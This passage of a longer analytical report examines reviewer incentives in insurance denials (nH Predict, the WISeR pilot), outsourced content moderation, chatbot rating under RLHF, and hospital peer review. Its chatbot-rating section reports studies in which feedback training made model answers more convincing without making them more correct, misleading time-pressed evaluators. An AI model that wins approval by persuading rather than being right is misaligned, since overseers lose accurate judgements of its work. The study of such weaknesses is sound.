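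The targets may still become evidence, even though that promise doesn't mention them. In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors. The judge also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could reflect wrongful denials, less waste or both. It also doesn't show how much was due to the algorithm and how much to NaviHealth's staff and rules, which arrived at the same time.

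UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations about the 1% target and discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, even though its spokesperson had explained the target to STAT in 2023. The court has not yet ruled on whether the algorithm replaced the doctors or whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

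### WISeR: contractors paid from savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 advance reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need approval for procedures such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulation and skin substitutes. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

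These companies receive contingent pay. As Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates it from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". In simplified form:

payment = s × q × A

Here A is what Medicare would have spent on those requests, s is the company's share of the savings and q is an adjustment for quality. If s were 10%, refusing a $5,000 procedure would earn the company $500 before the quality adjustment, and approving it would earn nothing.

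As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also audit the companies' decisions. But the clinician works for the company that gains from the denial, and a company that loses an appeal earns nothing for the case, the same as if it had approved the request. Most wrongful denials would probably never be appealed. If patients appealed 12% of denials and won 80% of those appeals, roughly the rates in Medicare Advantage, the company would still keep about 90% of the money from its denials. So most of the deterrence against wrongful denials has to come from the quality adjustment, the audits and the risk of losing the contract.

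The case for WISeR starts from the opposite incentive, which is to provide too much care. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, and *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) acknowledges that this can encourage them to order unnecessary ones. The treating doctor is then also a reviewer who gains if the procedure goes ahead. Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs.

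Critics object to the payment formula and to how the program has worked so far. Yaver argues that the program delays critical care for the patients who need it most. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called it "horrendous" and full of red tape. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the agency's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients.

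*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a second batch of records, which includes letters that CMS sent to the companies. According to Hanson, the agency challenged four of the six companies between January and March over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters are evidence of a bad start, but they also show that CMS was checking on the companies within weeks of the launch.

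The first results suggest WISeR is reducing the use of the procedures it targets. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in *JAMA*. In the first six months, use of steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted procedures by about 20%. Procedures outside the program showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients could be larger.

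These procedures usually have little value, so much of the reduction may be an improvement. But some patients benefit from them, and the totals don't separate patients who avoided a useless injection from those who missed a helpful one. The reduction also includes procedures that doctors stopped requesting. The study therefore measures how much care the program prevented, but not how accurately the companies reviewed requests.

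### What outside reviewers find

A Medicare Advantage patient who appeals can eventually reach a reviewer whom the insurer doesn't employ. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists five stages of appeal, and UnitedHealth accepts the list. The patient appeals first to the insurer, then to a quality improvement organization, an outside body that reviews Medicare cases. The patient can then ask that organization to reconsider its decision, and after that can appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

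Outside Medicare, most people with private insurance can ask for an external review, which some states call independent medical review. Who chooses the reviewer depends on the kind of plan.

| Type of coverage | First outside reviewer | Who assigns the case | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, end of nursing-home coverage | Quality improvement organization | CMS, by region | CMS |
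| Private insurance under a typical state system | Independent review organization | State regulator | Insurer |
| Employer-funded plan under the federal process | Independent review organization | The plan, which rotates cases among at least three organizations | The plan |

The first arrangement comes closest to structural independence. In the second, the insurer pays but can't choose the reviewer. In the third, the plan hires the organizations that judge it, although federal rules forbid it from rewarding them for supporting denials.

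Outside reviewers often disagree with insurers. In California, roughly seven in ten patients who apply for independent medical review get the treatment they requested, including cases in which the insurer reverses its denial before a reviewer rules. In Medicare Advantage, according to Potter, insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These appeals go to the insurer first, so in many of the successful ones the insurer reversed its own decision.

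Independence alone doesn't always settle the right answer, because reviewers who don't work for the insurer also disagree with each other. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly after that, while she still couldn't put weight on the leg. The quality improvement organization sided with the insurer, but a judge later sided with Millam. Her bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time she went home.

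Even a successful appeal may not protect a patient for long. Gloria Bent told Ross and Herman that she won two appeals over her husband's care in 2022. NaviHealth issued a third denial a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth said repeat denials can happen because an obstacle to going home no longer exists, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

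### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Lokken complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", because over 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies both claims, and neither number is well supported. The complaint alleges the 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the marketplace plans created by the Affordable Care Act.

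Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't establish the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, leaving 99,800 untested. The share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. The Medicare Advantage figures narrow that range only a little, to between 9.6% and 97.6%.

What matters is who appeals. The table shows two ways to get the complaint's numbers, assuming that appeals always reach the right answer.

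| | 10% of denials wrong | 90% of denials wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of wrong denials appealed | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Correct denials | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of correct denials appealed | 0.022% | 0.2% |
| Appeals won | 180 | 180 |
| Appeals lost | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, people with good grounds are much more likely to appeal, which seems plausible. But the sickest or most confused patients may have the strongest claims and be the least able to appeal. A reversal doesn't always show that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent in better records. Patients don't appeal approvals, so appeals never reveal unnecessary care that an insurer paid for.

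Checking a random sample of denials would avoid the bias that comes from looking only at those patients appeal. Independent doctors could examine the full medical records for 400 denials drawn at random from the 100,000. If they judged 40 to be wrong, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points, which would easily rule out a rate of 90%. A similar sample of approvals would show how much unnecessary care was approved, and comparing case managers would show whether those who met the 1% target ended more stays too soon.

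For a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors examine a random sample of 250 prior-authorization denials that large insurers had issued in June 2019. The doctors found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80% of appeals that succeed, but it still affects many patients because insurers deny millions of requests a year. The sample was small, and it doesn't give an error rate for nH Predict.

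Records from the Lokken case could allow a better estimate. UnitedHealth Group says it offered to produce records for a random sample of the patients the lawsuit hopes to represent, and that the plaintiffs never responded. But Judge Tunheim dismissed the claims that would have required the court to decide whether patients needed the care, so a trial might not show how many of the decisions were wrong, even if it showed who made them.

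## Outsourced content moderators and chatbot raters

Outsourced content moderators look at posts that users or AI systems have reported and decide whether the posts break a social media platform's rules. They can lose marks, and eventually their jobs, when they disagree with the person who rechecks their work, whereas case managers at NaviHealth missed a target when patients' stays ran past an algorithm's forecast. In content moderation, a missed error means a harmful post stays up, and a false flag means a harmless one is taken down.

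### What the platform buys

Few moderators work for the platform itself. In 2020 about 15,000 people reviewed posts for Facebook and Instagram, and outside contractors employed the great majority of them, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University study. Facebook writes the rules, supplies the software and sets an accuracy goal, while the contractor hires, trains, times and dismisses the moderators and bills Facebook for their hours. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the consulting firm Accenture charged Facebook $50 or more an hour for American moderators whose pay started at about $18. Accenture earned its margin from that gap and could keep it only as long as Facebook was satisfied.

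A contractor has reasons not to report problems. For *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), the journalist Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which ran a site with about 1,000 Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. Every moderator he asked said managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently because too many might annoy the client.

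A platform's preferred outcome is harder to identify than an insurer's. Posts that hold people's attention bring in advertising revenue, and removing them angers the people who wrote them. But a feed full of beheadings and spam would drive away users and advertisers, and the European Union can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU rules. So a platform may want more removals of one kind of post and fewer of another.

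Platforms earn money directly from scam ads they leave up. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta, Facebook's parent company, projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the documents, Meta barred an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. In the earlier model, this 95% cutoff is a high threshold c, which the company sets before any moderator sees a case.

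### Seconds per post, dollars per hour

Christopher Gray moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for a contractor called CPL. He told Barrett that team leaders set daily "game plans" with an average handling time of 30 to 60 seconds per post, or 600 to 800 posts in an eight-hour shift. When the queue backed up, he reviewed 1,000. Facebook said its contractors don't enforce quotas and encourage reviewers to take as long as they need.

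Both accounts can be partly true, because a throughput quota can be unofficial. A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel had no set target. He handled up to 400 posts a day, at less than 30 seconds each, and managers asked him to explain when his count fell into the 200s.

Another CPL moderator, Valera Zaicev, gave an account that helps separate the effect of the quota from the effect of outsourcing. In his first year he worked in Facebook's own Dublin building, reviewing threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics. He had 60 to 80 posts a day, or six to eight minutes each, and could consult Facebook employees who knew the region. CPL then moved him to its own building and raised his target to 350, which left 82 seconds per post. His new supervisors didn't know the slurs or the political tensions. Zaicev said quality fell, and that moderators under this pressure typically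 leave up material that perhaps should come down. CPL employed him throughout, so a change of employer can't explain the decline. But this is one man's recollection, and he lost expert help at the same time as his target rose, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate.

Pay was low. Moderators in Phoenix earned $15 an hour, about $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000. In Hyderabad, India, some started at about $3,300 a year. Time magazine reported in 2022 that Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, paid some of its Facebook moderators as little as $1.50 an hour after tax, and that workers described pressure to decide in about 50 seconds. Sama said it paid well above Kenya's minimum wage. Pay did not depend on which decision a moderator made. The risk of dismissal was what pushed moderators to meet their targets.

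The work itself can also wear down a reviewer's attention. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a California lawsuit by moderators who said that constant exposure to violent images had traumatised them. Accenture had by then asked moderators in Europe and the United States to sign a form acknowledging that the job could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. Some moderators at an Accenture site in Texas told Bloomberg that colleagues coped by paying as little attention to the posts as they could, which would make them miss more violations even if they had unlimited time.

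Kenyan courts have considered who employs outsourced content moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise a union, sued Sama and Meta in 2022, and a larger group of moderators later brought their own case. In June 2023 an employment judge found provisionally that Meta was the group's principal employer and Sama merely its agent. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the cases against it. Neither ruling decided whether the moderators' treatment was unlawful.

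### An accuracy score that measures agreement

Each week Facebook's system picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee, called a quality auditor, rechecked them, and Facebook's own staff then rechecked some of the auditor's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score was the share of decisions on which he and the auditors agreed. If it fell below 95%, his job was at risk. Barrett puts Facebook's general accuracy goal for its sites at 98%.

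A good back-check is random and independent. These audits use a random sample, so they avoid the problem with Medicare appeals, where only the cases that patients contest get a second look. But they aren't independent, because the auditors work for the contractor or the client and apply the same instructions. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel said. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant counted the decision as correct.

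Auditors can also mark a moderator wrong for a correct decision. Facebook's standards didn't explicitly ban images of erotic asphyxiation, and three former moderators told Newton that a team leader made up a rule that choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Suppose Facebook's policy staff would reject a local rule like that if asked, and it applies to three of the 55 posts in a week's audit. One moderator notices the mistake and ignores the rule, but her colleague and the auditor both follow it. The auditor then marks her wrong on those three posts and her colleague right.

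| | Posts decided correctly | Posts matching the auditor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator who ignores the bad rule | 55 | 52 | 94.5% |
| Colleague who follows it | 52 | 55 | 100% |

The better moderator misses the 95% target. She can appeal, but Cognizant had begun requiring a senior colleague to approve appeals before they reached the auditor. If she expects to lose, she is better off following the rule and saying nothing, so Facebook never learns that the rule is bad.

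With small samples, luck affects whether a moderator meets the target. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 97% of the time would still disagree on three or more of 55 posts, and so miss the target, in about 23% of weeks.

Moderators could spend much of the day disputing their scores. Gray once deleted a photo of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, believing that it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked him wrong, and the photo went back up. Clifford Jeudy, a moderator at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of the errors marked against him reversed. At that rate, a moderator marked wrong on six of 100 posts would raise his score from 94% to 98%. Gray and another Dublin moderator said CPL let them go because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

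The score can also be too harsh even when the rules are sound, because a moderator who rightly removes a post but picks the wrong reason from a long menu gets an error. This may help explain why whole sites fell short. The Phoenix site's score hovered around 92% in early 2019, and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported the same year that the Tampa site regularly missed its 98% target.

### The case for contractors and for consistency

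Facebook's arguments for outsourcing moderation are better than its critics sometimes allow. Arun Chandra, then the vice president in charge of outsourced moderation, told Barrett that contractors let the company hire people fluent in dozens of languages, cover nearly every time zone and move staff quickly in a crisis, as they did during unrest in Hong Kong and Iran. Language coverage was still incomplete, since moderators collectively understood more than 50 of the over 100 languages the platform supported.

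Companies also have a good reason to score moderators on agreement, because the same post should get the same answer in Manila and in Dublin. Facebook wrote very detailed rules to leave moderators little discretion. A moderator's own judgement isn't always better than the rulebook. Several people in Phoenix told Newton that colleagues had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and one auditor walked the floor promoting the idea that the Earth is flat. But the system lacked a way for moderators to report a bad rule without losing points for it.

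Barrett recommended that platforms employ moderators directly and double their number. He replied to Chandra that Facebook, which made $18.5 billion in profit in 2019, could hire its own staff around the world at some cost. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of error rates between employed and outsourced moderators doing the same work. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, but he didn't break the errors down by employer. At three million posts a day, that rate would mean over 300,000 mistakes daily.

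### Moderation after 2025

Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would leave the content moderation business, and Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023. The larger change since then is that platforms want less human review. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence from its filters before they removed a post and would focus them on serious violations. He acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer bad posts as a result. A few months later Meta ended a contract in Barcelona, and about 2,000 people lost their jobs. In August 2025 TikTok told hundreds of British moderators that it might cut their jobs. It was moving work to other offices and contractors and relying more on AI, which it said already made about 85% of its removals.

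Meta's own figures show the trade-off that the threshold model predicts. Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between late 2024 and early 2025, while violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that Facebook and Instagram removed a markedly smaller share of illegal content in early 2025. The timing fits the new policy but doesn't prove that the policy was the cause.

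In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules more accurately. Such systems don't get tired or fear dismissal, but platforms train and test them partly on moderators' past decisions, so a bad rule that moderators learned not to question can carry over into the software.

### What outside reviewers of platforms find

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, lets users take a platform's decision to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the costs and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

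One of the largest of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which checks whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026. It reversed 52% of decisions to remove posts and 63% of decisions to leave them up. Among decisions to leave up posts that users had reported, it reversed 70% for hate speech and 80% for scams, though there were only 45 scam cases.

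Somebody chose which of these cases to contest, so the figures, like the Medicare reversals, aren't error rates. Three campaign groups that were looking for violations supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 leave-up cases that the centre examined. The figures also don't measure moderators' performance, since software makes many of the decisions and some posts never get any review. Reversal rates also differ widely between sets of contested cases. Agence Europe reports European Commission figures showing that 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested over two years were reversed, presumably nearly all through the platforms' own complaint systems.

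In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the user won by default because the platform didn't send the centre the material. Including those cases would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. According to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified. That figure has a similar problem, because User Rights decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Where it did a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

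The Dublin centre started with a $15 million grant from a trust that Meta had set up, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars. The centre's three founding directors were also trustees of that trust. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, examined these links in its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) and was satisfied that Meta had no influence over cases, particularly after three unconnected directors joined. The regulator also checked the staff's contracts and found that their pay doesn't depend on how many disputes they handle or how those disputes are decided. At Cigna, by contrast, Debby Day's boss wrote that case volume helped determine raises and bonuses.

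The centre earns more when it gets more cases. Gulf News reported that it planned to charge companies around €100 per case. Users choose which body to approach, so a body that often sided with platforms might lose business. This incentive to favour users is the opposite of an insurer's, and the regulator limits it by monitoring fees and certifying each body for only five years.

A bigger weakness is that platforms can ignore the decisions. According to User Rights, TikTok followed the body's recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' complaints and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

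Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can overrule the company but reviews few cases. Meta created it in 2020 to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and must follow its ruling on each post. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes the funding as an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back money it has already paid in, although the Board will eventually need more. The Board picks important cases from those that users appeal or Meta refers. In 2021, out of more than a million appeals, it decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14.

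That 70% is an even weaker guide to ordinary moderation than the European figures, because the Board looks for hard cases. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page also lists "summary" decisions, in which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected the case. One in 2026 concerned a comment mocking a wheelchair user, which Meta had left up. These cases are all reversals by definition, but they show that Meta's staff sometimes find a mistake simply because somebody has made them look again.

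| | Who chooses the cases | Who pays | Platform decisions reversed | Must the platform comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | Users and campaign groups | Platforms, per case, after a start-up grant | 59% of cases examined | No |
| User Rights | Users | Platforms | 72% after substantive legal review | No |
| Oversight Board | The Board | Meta, through a trust | 14 of 20 in 2021 | Yes, for the post in question |

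The Oversight Board can also criticise Meta's rules, which a moderator in Phoenix could hardly do. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company has responded to.

### People who rate chatbots

AI companies use a similar chain of contractors to judge what their chatbots write. Some of the firms that supply content moderators also supply chatbot raters, who compare answers, check facts and mark harmful content. OpenAI, for instance, hired Sama in 2021 to label descriptions of violence and abuse for a safety filter. Time reported that OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

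In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust the scores until this formula matches the raters' choices as closely as possible:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

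The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Each choice a rater makes moves the scores a little, and the scores affect millions of later answers. Because this influence is indirect, a rater can't block an answer the way a medical director can block a payment.

Careless raters do more harm when they favour fluent answers than when they pick at random. If careful raters compare a plain, correct answer with a fluent, wrong one and choose the correct answer 80% of the time, it ends up with a score 1.39 higher. If half the raters are in a hurry and pick at random, the correct answer is chosen 65% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.62, so the chatbot still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly. If the hurried half always pick the fluent answer, the correct one is chosen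 only 40% of the time and scores 0.41 lower than the wrong one, so training pushes the chatbot towards fluent mistakes.

### Time limits and disagreement at Google's contractors

Google's raters have said they were rushed and pressured to agree. In 2023 they were checking answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Bloomberg's documents, quoted by OSNews, gave them as little as three minutes to check answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws.

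By 2025 much of this work had gone to GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. One of its raters told the Guardian that she began with 30 minutes per task and soon had 15, for answers of around 500 words. Reading one takes about two minutes, which leaves enough time to check a recipe but probably not an answer about chemotherapy. Android Authority reports that raters had earlier been told to skip any prompt that needed expertise they lacked. In late 2024 GlobalLogic told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

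When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic could call a meeting to settle on one answer. A rater told the Guardian that in practice the more forceful person pressed the other to give in. The developer then sees a unanimous rating even though the raters had disagreed. Some disagreement is normal even among carefully chosen raters. The people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, although OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers.

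Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its models. Outsiders can't check how Google uses the ratings, but if its account is right, a hurried rating would distort Google's assessment of its chatbot more than the chatbot itself.

Conditions like these seem to be common elsewhere. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. The groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. Unpaid time on some platforms also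 gives workers a reason to rush their paid tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which 34% of working time was unpaid.

Complaining can be risky for raters. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a labour complaint over GlobalLogic's treatment of raters who discussed pay (Fortune, 2025). Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, said the company introduced a new policy on its online "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey there. Later in 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters. Some saw the layoffs as retaliation, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

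### What haste and AI assistance do to ratings

Experiments show that people reviewing answers quickly can miss many errors, especially after a chatbot has been trained on human feedback. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers before and after such training. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. People then accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. Everybody worked under a time limit, so the study doesn't show how much more time would have helped. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded confident. A reward model learns this kind of mistake when raters share it.

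Raters may also use an AI to do the job. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. Summarising is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so the share among chatbot raters could be lower. But the temptation grows as the time per task falls, and a developer that unknowingly gets another chatbot's judgement loses the independent human opinion it paid for.

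### How far AI graders have replaced raters

Developers now also use AI graders openly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, had a model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers compared AI and human feedback for training models to summarize text. Human judges preferred the model trained on AI feedback to an untuned baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer without a human or AI grader.

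As a result, companies have come to rely less on generalist raters. Wired saw GlobalLogic documents suggesting that the company was using its raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 generalist annotators in September 2025 and said it would hire many more specialists. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to do their own jobs. By late 2026 AI graders are a normal part of training, and people work more on expert questions, writing the graders' criteria and checking samples of their output. The leading companies don't appear to publish what share of ratings still comes from people, so outsiders can't tell how far AI has replaced them.

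An AI grader has no quota to meet or supervisor to fear, which removes two causes of missed errors. But the developer still chooses the grader, writes its instructions and decides whether it is good enough, often by measuring how closely its choices match those of human raters. If those raters were hurried and preferred the fluent answer, a grader that copied them would score well, just as Miguel and his auditor would have if both had allowed the heroin.

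## Hospital doctors reviewing their colleagues

Hospital doctors who review their colleagues have more freedom than outsourced content moderators, because they rarely have to match an auditor's answers to keep their jobs. But they know the colleague they are judging, may depend on that colleague for referrals, and belong to a hospital that earns money from the operations they might stop. An AI company employee who has to judge a colleague's model is in a similar position.

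### How a review works

American hospitals grant doctors "clinical privileges", which specify what each doctor may do there. Many of these doctors run their own practices and aren't on the hospital's payroll. A committee of the medical staff reviews the quality of their care. A death, an unplanned second operation or a complaint can start a review, and hospitals also check routine samples. A doctor in the same specialty usually reads the patient's record and scores the care. Veterans' hospitals use three levels: most experienced clinicians would have handled the case the same way, might have handled it differently, or would have handled it differently.

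A poor score often leads only to a conversation or a letter. If the committee sees a pattern, it can make the doctor operate under a colleague's supervision, or recommend that the hospital restrict or end the doctor's privileges. The doctor can then ask for a hearing. When patients seem to be in immediate danger, the hospital can suspend the doctor first (a "summary suspension") and review the care afterwards.

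### Leniency and rivalry

A reviewer who finds fault with a colleague can lose a friend or a source of income. Surgeons get many of their patients through other doctors' referrals, and anaesthetists depend on surgeons for work. These losses are part of k, the penalty for objecting in the earlier model of the reviewer's choice. The hospital also has reasons to keep a busy doctor. The health care firm Merritt Hawkins estimated that the average neurosurgeon brings a hospital $2.4 million a year in revenue, according to ProPublica. A doctor who loses privileges may also sue.

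Competitors, however, can gain from wrongly flagging a colleague. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people. In 1973 he turned down a partnership in the Astoria Clinic and set up his own practice. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the clinic's doctors then sent patients to surgeons up to 50 miles away instead of to him. They often refused to cover for him, but criticised him for lacking backup. Doctors from the clinic also made up most of the staff at the town's only hospital. In 1981 one of them asked the hospital to review Patrick's privileges, and another chaired the committee that heard his defence. The committee's members refused to testify about their own bias, and Patrick resigned before they ruled.

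A jury found that the clinic's partners had acted to injure a competitor. It awarded Patrick $650,000, which antitrust law tripled to $1.95 million. The verdict is strong evidence of the partners' motive, but it doesn't show whether Patrick was a good surgeon. One complaint concerned a patient his new associate had left unattended, and a rival can report a real problem in order to hurt a competitor. In a town that small, almost every doctor qualified to judge a surgeon is likely to be a partner or a competitor.

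### The 1986 Act and bad-faith reviews

The partners argued that Oregon supervised peer review closely enough to exempt them from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no state official reviewed the committees' decisions or had the power to overturn them. The Court left Congress to consider the argument that such lawsuits would scare doctors away from peer review.

By then Congress had passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which protects hospitals and reviewers from most claims for damages. To be protected, they must make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that their action is justified and will improve care. Courts presume that they met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The hospital can appoint the hearing panel, but under the Act's standard procedure no member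 may be a direct competitor of the accused doctor. *Law and the Physician* (1993) notes that the protection applies whether or not a state supervises the review.

Doctors who accuse a hospital of "sham peer review", a bad-faith review meant to get rid of them, now have a hard time winning damages. Courts ask whether the action was reasonable on the facts the reviewers had, so evidence of spite isn't enough. In 2004 a Texas jury awarded the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner about $366 million after a Dallas hospital had suspended some of his privileges. The trial judge cut the award, and in 2008 an appeals court threw out the rest because the Health Care Quality Improvement Act protected the hospital and its doctors. Nobody knows how common bad-faith reviews are, because doctors who lose their privileges have a reason to allege one and confidentiality laws make it hard for outsiders to check.

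### The Data Bank and how hospitals avoid it

The 1986 Act also created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which opened in 1990 to stop dangerous doctors from hiding their records by moving to another hospital or state. Hospitals must consult it before granting privileges and every two years afterwards, but patients can't look up their doctors. In *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), a dispute over an NPDB report, a federal court described the database as primarily an alert system.

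NPDB's guidance, *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, requires hospitals to report a doctor when a review of the doctor's competence or conduct restricts their privileges for more than 30 days. They must also report doctors who give up privileges while under investigation or in return for the hospital not investigating.

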